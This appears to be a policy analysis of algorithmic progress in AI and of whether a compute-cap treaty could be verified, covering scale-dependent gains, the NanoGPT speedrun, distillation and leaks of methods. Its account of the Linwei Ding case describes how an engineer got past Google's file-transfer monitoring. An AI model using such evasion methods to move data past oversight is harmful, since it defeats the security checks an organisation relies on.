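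A person with experience would probably have tried far fewer things. Even so, inspectors working under the treaty draft would have trouble detecting the search. The draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP applies to each training run, and these runs averaged about 2 × 10^18. The agents used about 42 chips at a time, over the limit of 16, but with 16 they would have finished in five weeks.

Barnett's figures for computing power may also be too low for other reasons. He counted only the paper that introduced each method, not the work it built on or the larger trials in which other teams confirmed that it worked. He had no access to the methods that companies keep secret, and he left out post-training. However, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, so they used more computing power than they needed. Under a cap, they would stop unpromising runs earlier and turn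 to ideas that take less computing power to test.

The compute used to develop an innovation has also been rising. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount, the total grew about 2.5 times a year, while the price of computing fell much more slowly. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The treaty draft bans runs of that size outright, and one would keep a single eight-chip server busy for ten years. But the trend may only reflect researchers using whatever compute they have. Barnett found that the compute used in a paper rises with the hardware its authors owned, as one would expect if much of that compute were optional.

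### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Barnett counted each innovation once, whether it saved 5% of the compute or 95%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates how much compute some of them saved. In experiments called ablations, Gundlach and colleagues built a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

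Most of the differences were small. A newer activation function, the rule that sets how strongly each unit of the network responds, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. The largest single gains, from the optimizer and from the placement and type of normalization, were each a little under a factor of 2.

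The gains also did not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, although the results for each component separately implied a factor of 3.43. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. The published gains for individual methods therefore exaggerate what a developer gets by adopting all of them. They also found that the inventors of a method usually report a bigger gain than later researchers who test it against other methods.

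Changing the whole design mattered much more. Before 2017 most language models used a network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and compared how their loss fell. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

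The reason lies in the slopes. For each design, the results fit a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. A Transformer with the four old components had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one, so the advantage of those newer parts barely grows at all.

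Extending the line from 3 × 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 8,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the gains they could account for to this change and the corrected ratio of data to parameters. They estimate a total gain of 21,400 times at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but only 155 times for a model held at 10^18 FLOP.

If most gains behave like this, a developer confined to small runs gets little from new methods. To get the full benefit, it has to use more chips and power, eventually enough for inspectors to detect the facility. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explicitly applies this conclusion to the MIRI draft. If software progress at a fixed size of run is slower than the usual estimates, a cap on the size of runs will hold for longer,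 and the case for also restricting research is weaker. Forethought adds that the opposite plan, in which governments let training runs grow but try to suppress new algorithms, would work badly because the gains would become too large to miss. For example, even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM a hundredfold.

How much easier this makes a developer to detect depends on what scale counts as large. One eight-H100 server can perform 10^23 FLOP in a year, so the two servers that the treaty draft allows could perform 2 × 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at that scale to be a factor of 21,400. A violator willing to train for a year could therefore get much of the benefit without a building that anyone would notice, though it would still be far behind developers who train with a thousand times as much computing power.

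The figures for 10^23 FLOP are also weak. The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across a more than millionfold range with no measurements. Ho, in the review for Epoch AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating". Small errors in the slopes become very large over that range. The paper's first version put the total gain for 2023 at 6,930, and a revised version puts it at 3,360. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the revised estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

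They also admit that someone might find better settings for a large LSTM, since hardly anybody has tried to scale one. Extrapolating from small runs has also misled researchers before. The other big gain they list, the corrected ratio of data to parameters, replaced a rule that OpenAI researchers had derived in 2020 partly from models that were too small.

The two large gains differ in how hard they were to find. The Transformer was already better than its rivals in experiments that a modern server could repeat in an afternoon. The wrong ratio was nearly harmless at small scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23, so a team with one server could easily have taken the difference for noise. Discovering a scale-dependent method doesn't necessarily take much compute, and a team may be able to recognise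 one in small experiments by how quickly its results improve as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017.

It is unclear which of these cases is more typical. Mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, counts in their totals as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two later studies in which the design's advantage grows with compute, but the advantage is 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 times at only 10^20 FLOP in the other.

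### Better data

A different explanation is that developers have mostly been improving the data. Ho thinks *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes the best case for this. Developers now tailor their training text to the tasks they want models to do well, and companies earn more than a billion dollars a year supplying training data.

Distillation shows how much compute the right data can save. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT after training with about 3% of the compute, although BERT itself had to be trained once first. Millidge thought in 2025 that algorithms were starting to matter more again, with reinforcement learning, new designs from DeepSeek and Google, and a new optimizer called Muon.

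Patel and Han compared the two explanations directly. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and switching recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The product of these gains is 44, but when Patel and Han changed both, they measured a gain of 1.57 times per year, or only about 15 times over the six years. As with the components of the Transformer, the separate gains overstate the gain from combining them.

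These results contradict Gundlach and colleagues less than they seem to. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their period excludes the switch to Transformers, the largest gain in the other study. Their biggest run would take an eight-H100 server less than an hour, which is too small for many scale-dependent gains to appear. Patel and Han think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping them from crashing or running out of memory, and measuring the compute saved in small runs doesn't capture that benefit.

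How much of the data gain comes from better text is also open to dispute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), by one of Gundlach's team, points out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same pages about ten times. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later matched the largest GPT-2 on one common test with less than 30 billion tokens (word fragments) of filtered text, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original. Some of that saving came from not repeating the data. The post's guess is that better text, at the same quantity, gave a 2- to 4-fold gain.

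The difference between architecture and data matters for a cap on compute. Filtering data seems to help small models most, because they have little room for useless text. Patel and Han suspect that a large model can absorb nearly everything and sort it out, and Forethought cites a paper in which filtering stops helping once there is enough compute. Data work may therefore be most useful to the developers a treaty is trying to hold back, who are limited to small training runs. The work also doesn't require a large data center, since each test of a new filter takes only a small model.

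The measured rate is slow, which is somewhat reassuring. If the compute requirement fell by a factor of 1.57 each year, the hundredfold gap between the treaty draft's two thresholds would take about ten years to close, compared with two years at Ho's best guess. But the experiment did not cover distillation or training on text written by other models, which are the obvious ways for a developer with few chips to catch up.

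### A recipe that improved in public

Companies hide most of their progress, so the clearest record of training methods improving comes from a competition. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, described in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100s. They can change nearly anything except the text. Keller Jordan, who started the competition, publishes each record with its code and, for most of them, a log of the run.

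The starting point was a program by Karpathy that took 45 minutes in May 2024.

| When | Record | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's program, which reproduces the smallest GPT-2 |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and a newer way to encode word order |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Newer activation function, normalization and starting values |
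| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Among other things, a faster way for the model to look back over long texts |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Many small changes, including lower-precision arithmetic |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.3 minutes | More small changes |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a table of short word sequences |

The last entry, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), improved on the previous record of 39.9 seconds nearly sixfold. Its program looks up n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words or word fragments, and gives the model hints about what comes next. This one idea brought a larger improvement than all the earlier changes since the start of 2025 combined. It may well help a large model less, because a large model has room to memorise common phrases. The recorded times also exclude preparation, and compiling the program took about five minutes in early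 2025. Still, the competition as a whole has cut training time about 400-fold on the same eight chips.

These results are easy to copy. In early 2025 the training script was several hundred lines long, and a newcomer with a suitable server could download the code and data and start a record-setting run with five commands. Muon's central routine is 14 lines of Python. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), many of the later improvements had appeared only in the project's own files, so an analyst who followed only academic papers would have missed them.

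The optimizer Muon is the strongest evidence that a method found on one server can matter at the frontier. Jordan and others developed it partly through an even smaller competition, on recognising objects in tiny photographs. A model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each piece of text as one trained with the standard optimizer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot first had to modify Muon and test it on larger models, so confirming that the method worked took more computing power than discovering it.

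Most speedrun tricks have no such history, and Jordan expects that some of them won't work in larger models. In October 2024 the speedrun's recipe was about three and a half times faster than Karpathy's program. Scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code, making it about 2.5 times cheaper. About two thirds of the advantage remained when the model was twelve times larger, though the two comparisons used different tests.

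In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy said that by January 2026 he could train a model better than the largest GPT-2 in three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. OpenAI's training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold. Many of the recent savings came from the speedrun. Chips also became roughly ten times cheaper for the same work, which leaves a factor of about 60 for everything else, or 1.8 times a year. The post on dark energy reaches a similar rate, 1.6 times a year, for the algorithms alone. Both figures predate Brunborg's jump, a sixfold gain in a single step, which shows that an average rate can give little warning of a sudden improvement.

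### Trials with AI agents

A spy or a careful reader may get a description of a method without its code. Several trials have tested whether AI agents can turn such a description into a working program.

In 2025, AI agents were poor at reproducing known methods. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Across 6,840 attempts, the best agents recovered less than half of the speed-up, even with detailed hints about what to change. In OpenAI's PaperBench, a harder test from April 2025, agents had to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21%. Researchers who had or were working towards doctorates scored 41% on a few of the papers after two days of work.

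The agents tested in 2025 failed to reproduce the best human work on the speedrun, but newer ones have improved on it. In the 2026 experiment with 10,000 runs, two agents beat the human record for the speedrun's optimizer contest, in which entrants may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* describes an automated system from the company Recursive that lowered the main record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. Neither gain was large, and a person chose the contest in both cases.

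Prime Intellect then ran a broader comparison, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, in which 18 models made 153 attempts at the optimizer contest. Each attempt ran on a single server with eight H200s for up to about eight days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, according to the results page, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. It reached the target in 2,726 steps after 8.7 days and closed 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. GPT-5.5, one of the models behind the earlier record, closed 8% in about a day.

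The human record had meanwhile improved to about 2,600 steps, going by the page's percentages, so people were still ahead, though possibly with help from AI. It is also hard to tell how much of the models' results came from discovery, because the speedrun's code is public and a newer model may have read some of the solutions during training. The distinction hardly matters for detecting copying, since a model that remembers a method and can get it working transfers it to another laboratory without any contact between the two.

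In these trials, the task was to find any improvement that lowered the number of steps, whereas in the 2025 tests it was to rebuild a particular method from a description. The speedrun is also a far smaller and tidier problem than a full frontier recipe, with a quick and reliable score. But the trials show that an agent can now do useful research on small models for a week on one server, with no research staff whom an inspector could interview.

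### What would settle it

Barnett and the speedrun suggest that researchers can find good methods with very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that worthwhile gains appear only with a lot of compute. Both can be true, as they were for the Transformer, but they support different treaties. Nobody has tested how often a method found in small runs remains as useful in large ones.

Training a larger LSTM would resolve part of the dispute cheaply. At the price Karpathy paid, about $3 an hour per chip, a run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,000 and would be ten thousand times larger than the largest LSTM run behind the extrapolation. LSTMs use modern chips inefficiently and would need careful tuning, so the actual cost might be ten or twenty times higher, but a university could still afford it. If the LSTM's loss matched the prediction, the case for strongly scale-dependent gains would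 be much stronger. If the loss were lower than predicted, the Transformer's estimated advantage at large scale would shrink, possibly a great deal.

The more useful experiment would limit the computing power used in the search itself. Several teams, of people or AI agents, would start from the same open recipe. Each would have a fixed budget of 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP for all its experiments, including failed ones. An outside laboratory would then train models with each team's final recipe, in runs of different sizes up to 10^23 FLOP, and measure the compute-efficiency gain over the original. The largest runs would cost about $200,000 each. The teams would have to start from the newest recipe available, because they would already know how to improve one from 2019. Some teams would need to work on data and others on the algorithm alone, to separate the two explanations.

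If the teams with 10^20 FLOP did nearly as well as those with a thousand times more, software progress would continue under almost any limit on chips that governments could enforce, and inspectors would have to look for researchers rather than for the power lines that supply data centers. If the methods found with little compute lost most of their advantage in the large runs, a cap on compute would slow research too, and a treaty could probably do without a ban on research.

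## How quickly methods spread between AI developers

Companies rarely admit which of their methods they learned from a competitor, so researchers usually estimate how fast methods spread by measuring how many months pass before one developer's models do as well as another's. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best models of any kind. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, and in October 2026 it found that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months on cyber skills. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

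These short leads show only that rivals soon reached similar results. The rivals may have copied the leader's methods, found their own, or trained on the leader's outputs.

### How to calculate a lag

The figures for general ability come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A model's lag is the time since a leading model first reached the same score.

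The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, and the first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had already scored higher in August 2025, and the lag is eight and a half months. If it is at the top, Kimi K2.6 was ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released the month before. The lag is probably less uncertain than this range implies, because the intervals for other recent models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that an error would move all the scores together.

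A lag calculated this way shows how long ago the leading models were as good as today's best open-weight model, but it doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match today's leading models.

Public benchmarks may also understate the lag by almost half. The best open-weight models of 2026 were four to six months behind on nine benchmarks with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on eight with private questions. Some developers probably trained on the published questions, either deliberately or because they failed to filter them out. The private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

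### What else affects a lag

A developer that knew all of the leader's methods could still be months behind because it had fewer chips. Suppose the follower always has 1/r of the leader's compute, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. If both use equally good methods, the follower's lag in years is

lag = ln r / ln g.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that software progress is about threefold a year and that the compute used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, so g, the product of the two, is 15. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about ten months (0.85 years) behind. With Ho's best guess of tenfold software progress, g is 50 and the lag is seven months, the same as the average Chinese lag.

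A tenfold difference in compute is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of Kimi K2.6. It estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much for GPT-5, but labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, slightly below GPT-5. Chinese developers' whole lag may therefore come from a shortage of chips rather than from worse methods.

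Distillation raises a follower's scores without teaching it how the leader trained its model. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders argue that the capability gap therefore understates how far behind open-weight developers' algorithms are. A developer could be only a few months behind in capability despite a large disadvantage in chips or methods, because distillation partly offsets it.

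Release dates also distort the comparison. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished the first stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model. If a leader holds a model back for seven months and a rival eight months behind releases its equivalent immediately, the rival will appear to be one month behind.

Even when two laboratories use the same method, it is hard to tell where each got it. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the corrected ratio of data to parameters before Google DeepMind published it in 2022. Someone comparing the three companies' models before then could not have told whether the ratio had leaked from one company or each had found it independently. After DeepMind published it, any developer could use the ratio without taking a secret.

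### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, but it kept the training recipe secret and hid the full reasoning from users. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, along with a paper explaining how R1 was trained.

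The lag depends on which date starts the clock.

| Starting point | Date | Time until R1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has an early version of the work, known as Q* | By November 2023 | At least 14 months |
| OpenAI releases o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | A little over 4 months |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 | 5 December 2024 | About 6 weeks |

Epoch AI scored o1-preview at 134.6 and o1 at 140.6 in a 2025 index table, and R1 at 139.3 in a later one. It revised the index in between, so small differences mean little, but R1 was clearly better than o1-preview and about as good as o1. By the method used for Kimi K2.6, R1's lag is about six weeks if o1 scored at least as high as R1 on the same version of the index. If o1 scored slightly lower, the lag is zero, because no earlier model had reached R1's score. The 14 months is a better measure of how long OpenAI had the idea to itself, although even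 this assumes that nobody else was working on it.

DeepSeek's paper describes a fairly simple method. The company gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. Researchers had already published work on reinforcement learning for language models and on getting models to reason in steps, but until OpenAI released o1 they lacked evidence that the combination would work so well at scale. OpenAI could keep its method secret, but it could not sell o1 without revealing that such a method existed. This is the difficulty Arrow described, in which using information reveals part of it.

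OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though some of the web pages in its training data contained them. DeepSeek may have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's o1 model and also worked out the method behind o1 on its own, so proof of distillation would not show where DeepSeek got the method.

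R1 also cost more to develop than it seemed. Press reports often cited $5.6 million, which was DeepSeek's figure for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded earlier research and test runs, and cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek could follow OpenAI quickly because it already had good researchers and many chips. After DeepSeek published the method, developers with far fewer resources could use it too.

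### Copying a model's answers

To distil a model, a developer collects its answers to a large number of questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, into six smaller models that other companies had designed, using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The smaller models learned to reason without going through reinforcement learning themselves. Even if DeepSeek had kept R1's recipe secret, anyone who collected enough of R1's answers could have gained much of the recipe's benefit.

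On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

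People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters cites an unnamed American official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

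American officials have an interest in concluding that Chinese progress depends on American models, since that gives them more reason to act, while Chinese companies want credit for their own research. Chinese developers publish methods that others adopt, which is good evidence that distillation doesn't explain all of their progress, but it doesn't show how far behind they would be without distillation. If American companies found a way to block it, the change in the lag over the following year would be much better evidence.

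A model's owner can detect distillation more easily than most copying, because every question passes through the owner's computers. The owner's logs may show groups of accounts sending unusually many similar questions. But a careful copier can spread the questions over many accounts, and legitimate customers also send questions in bulk. An inspector visiting the copier's data centre would see an ordinary training run on a file of text.

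### How security experts expect methods to leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how someone might steal an algorithmic idea and what it would take to prevent it. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten filled in worksheets. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Participants judged which attacks were feasible for five levels of attacker, from one person with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years. The researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale and compared them with ratings of how well defences would work.

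The study lists 44 kinds of attack, 38 of them taken from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights, the trained parameters of a model. The six new ones include questioning former employees, steering a conversation towards secret work, and reading someone's screen over their shoulder. These methods could be enough to steal an idea, even though they would be hopeless for stealing a terabyte file. Workshop participants said that even something as important as the Transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

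The experts repeatedly said they worried more about attacks through people, such as bribery, seduction and casual questioning, than about hacking. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not know which details their employer considers secret. The experts also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

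The study sets out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, and sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | A crime syndicate with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal secrecy labels, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
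| 4 | A leading state hacking group with up to $10 million | Rooms shielded against eavesdropping, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The study gives no price for the fifth level, but it describes the working conditions. Researchers would work only in approved buildings, on networks isolated from the outside world. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret areas, although researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several. The company would need separate suppliers for different areas, and probably help from the government. Some buildings could take years to finish. The study says only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the strongest operations.

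Most AI companies would find this very hard to accept while competing for staff. The experts disagreed about whether the highest levels were worth the cost. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for shielded rooms, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential.

These are opinions about what attackers could do, not evidence of how often anyone steals an AI method. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research, compared with three in attacks through people, so the study is probably a better guide to how secrets leak in general than to how useful a leaked AI method would be. Still, the study's emphasis on conversation fits what economists found in other industries, where rivals usually learned the details of a new process within about a year.

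### What insiders know and take with them

Buck and Anders estimate how far ahead of outsiders an AI company's employees are. Buck's median guess is that getting a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that comes with it, would be as useful as knowing now what Buck will know in 2.5 months. The employees Buck asked gave a similar median.

The figure of two and a half months measures how useful the information is for making AI safe, not how long a training method stays secret, and Buck ranks algorithms as the least important part of that information. Buck is also an unusually well-informed outsider who talks to company researchers all the time and reports that some have volunteered what seemed to be important company secrets. An outsider without such friends would be further behind. But an employee knows only one company's secrets and, much like an outsider,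 has to wait to hear about the others.

The estimate also averages over very different cases. Buck and Anders say OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and they believe there are fewer secrets that important now. They expect employees' advantage over outsiders to shrink in the near term, because competition forces companies to release models quickly. But if one company used AI to speed up its research and pulled far ahead, it could stop releasing its best models, and outsiders might then know much less.

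Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading laboratories in 2026 as a closely connected system that hires from the same small group of people. Within a month, Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI, which would make her the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up in a year.

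Departing researchers remember which experiments failed, even if the company forbids them to take documents. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise that something they know is a trade secret, because it may seem to be part of being good at their job.

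Companies sometimes sue over confidential information. Apple has accused OpenAI in court of using Apple's internal codenames to get such information out of job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios. Researchers don't have to hide a change of employer, and many announce it, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out what they tell their new colleagues.

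### How Google caught an engineer

Copying files is riskier than remembering ideas because computers record the copying. But a company can have those records and still miss a theft, as the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows.

The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes how Ding got around Google's monitoring of file transfers. He copied confidential material into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He moved more than 500 files this way between May 2022 and May 2023. During that time he became chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up and then founded his own company, without telling Google about either.

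Google first became suspicious in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files. According to The Wire China, some contained information about other employees, and the staff wondered whether he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called Ding, who was in China, by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted Google's confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

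Three weeks later, someone tipped off Google that Ding had been pitching to investors in Beijing. He had appeared on stage in November as the chief executive of his own company, with a slide about building a computing platform like Google's. Google then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. Security cameras had also recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

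In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

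Google had transfer logs, badge records, cameras and a trained investigator, but still needed a tip to discover the theft. The tip came only because Ding advertised his new company in public. A thief working for a government laboratory would have no need to attract investors. The Wire China also reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. Although prosecutors had access to his messages and accounts, the three-week trial did not show that another developer had received Google's designs.

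The files Ding uploaded concerned chips and the software that runs large clusters, whose details fill thousands of pages. Someone stealing a new training method might not have needed to upload anything. When a business partner asked about Google's internal library, Ding replied that its documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Whatever the law says, a company has little control over what its former employees know.

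### How long a secret lasts

A developer can keep an algorithmic idea from others for a while, which makes the idea temporarily excludable in Romer's terms. The evidence on models and insiders suggests that this period usually lasts months, or a year or more for an unusually well-kept secret. This evidence is weak because the lags measure how long other developers take to match results, rather than to learn the methods behind them, and because it excludes secrets that never came out.

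Methods spread quickly partly because a method stays secret only while every laboratory that knows it keeps quiet. Suppose one laboratory has a secret method, and each of its rivals has a 5% chance every month of discovering it independently and publishing it. With one rival, the secret lasts 20 months on average. With five, it lasts a little over four months, even if nobody steals it. DeepSeek, for example, ended OpenAI's advantage over all its rivals by publishing its own version of OpenAI's method.

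Keeping a method secret for a few months can help a company a great deal, since that may be long enough to release a better model first, but it does much less to protect an agreement meant to last for decades. If one laboratory finds a prohibited method, secrecy is unlikely to keep it from others for long, and its spread may be hard to detect.

| How a method reaches another developer | What the developer gets | Who could notice |
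|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | The idea | Only the laboratory that found it |
| Publication | The idea, and often the code | Everyone can see the paper, but not who uses it |
| Conversation | The idea | The people talking |
| A new employee | Ideas and some tacit skill | Both employers see the move, but only the new one learns what the person passes on |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, without the recipe | The owner of the stronger model, by studying its logs |
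| Copied files | Documents or code | The owner, by studying its logs |

The owner's logs are most useful for detecting distillation and copied files, but an inspector would need the owner's cooperation to use them. If the owner is a company in a rival country, it may not want to show an international inspector who has been reading its most valuable files.

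## The indirect traces of software progress and what they can prove

Inspectors who can't read a company's logs have to infer software progress from indirect traces, such as the people it hires, the chips it rents and the prices it charges. All of these also have innocent causes, so a trace is good evidence only if a cheat would leave it much more often than an honest organisation would.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check compliance with the draft treaty's ban on research. The traces depend on who is cheating, and Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and a hidden data centre. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, already known to inspectors and mostly law-abiding, might carry on with work it is very good at. Academics with little money might continue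 out of conviction, but their progress would probably be slow unless they found an entirely new approach.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for watching organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher doesn't count five of the 28 as verification in the usual sense. For example, a president who publicly calls secret AI work a serious offence may deter some of it, but doesn't learn whether it is happening.

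For covert projects, Scher prefers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. For declared organisations, Scher prefers software that reviews their code and monitors what they use AI models for. These rankings are informal judgements of benefits and drawbacks, since nobody has tried any of these methods under a ban on AI research.

### People

Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people have the rare skills needed for frontier AI research. That is few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if some of them disappeared from their usual jobs. But a treaty that made the research a crime would itself send most of them to new jobs. Scher guesses that total effort on the research would then fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. With thousands of people changing employers at about the same time, it might be hard to distinguish someone who left for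 a secret government laboratory from someone who left for a bank.

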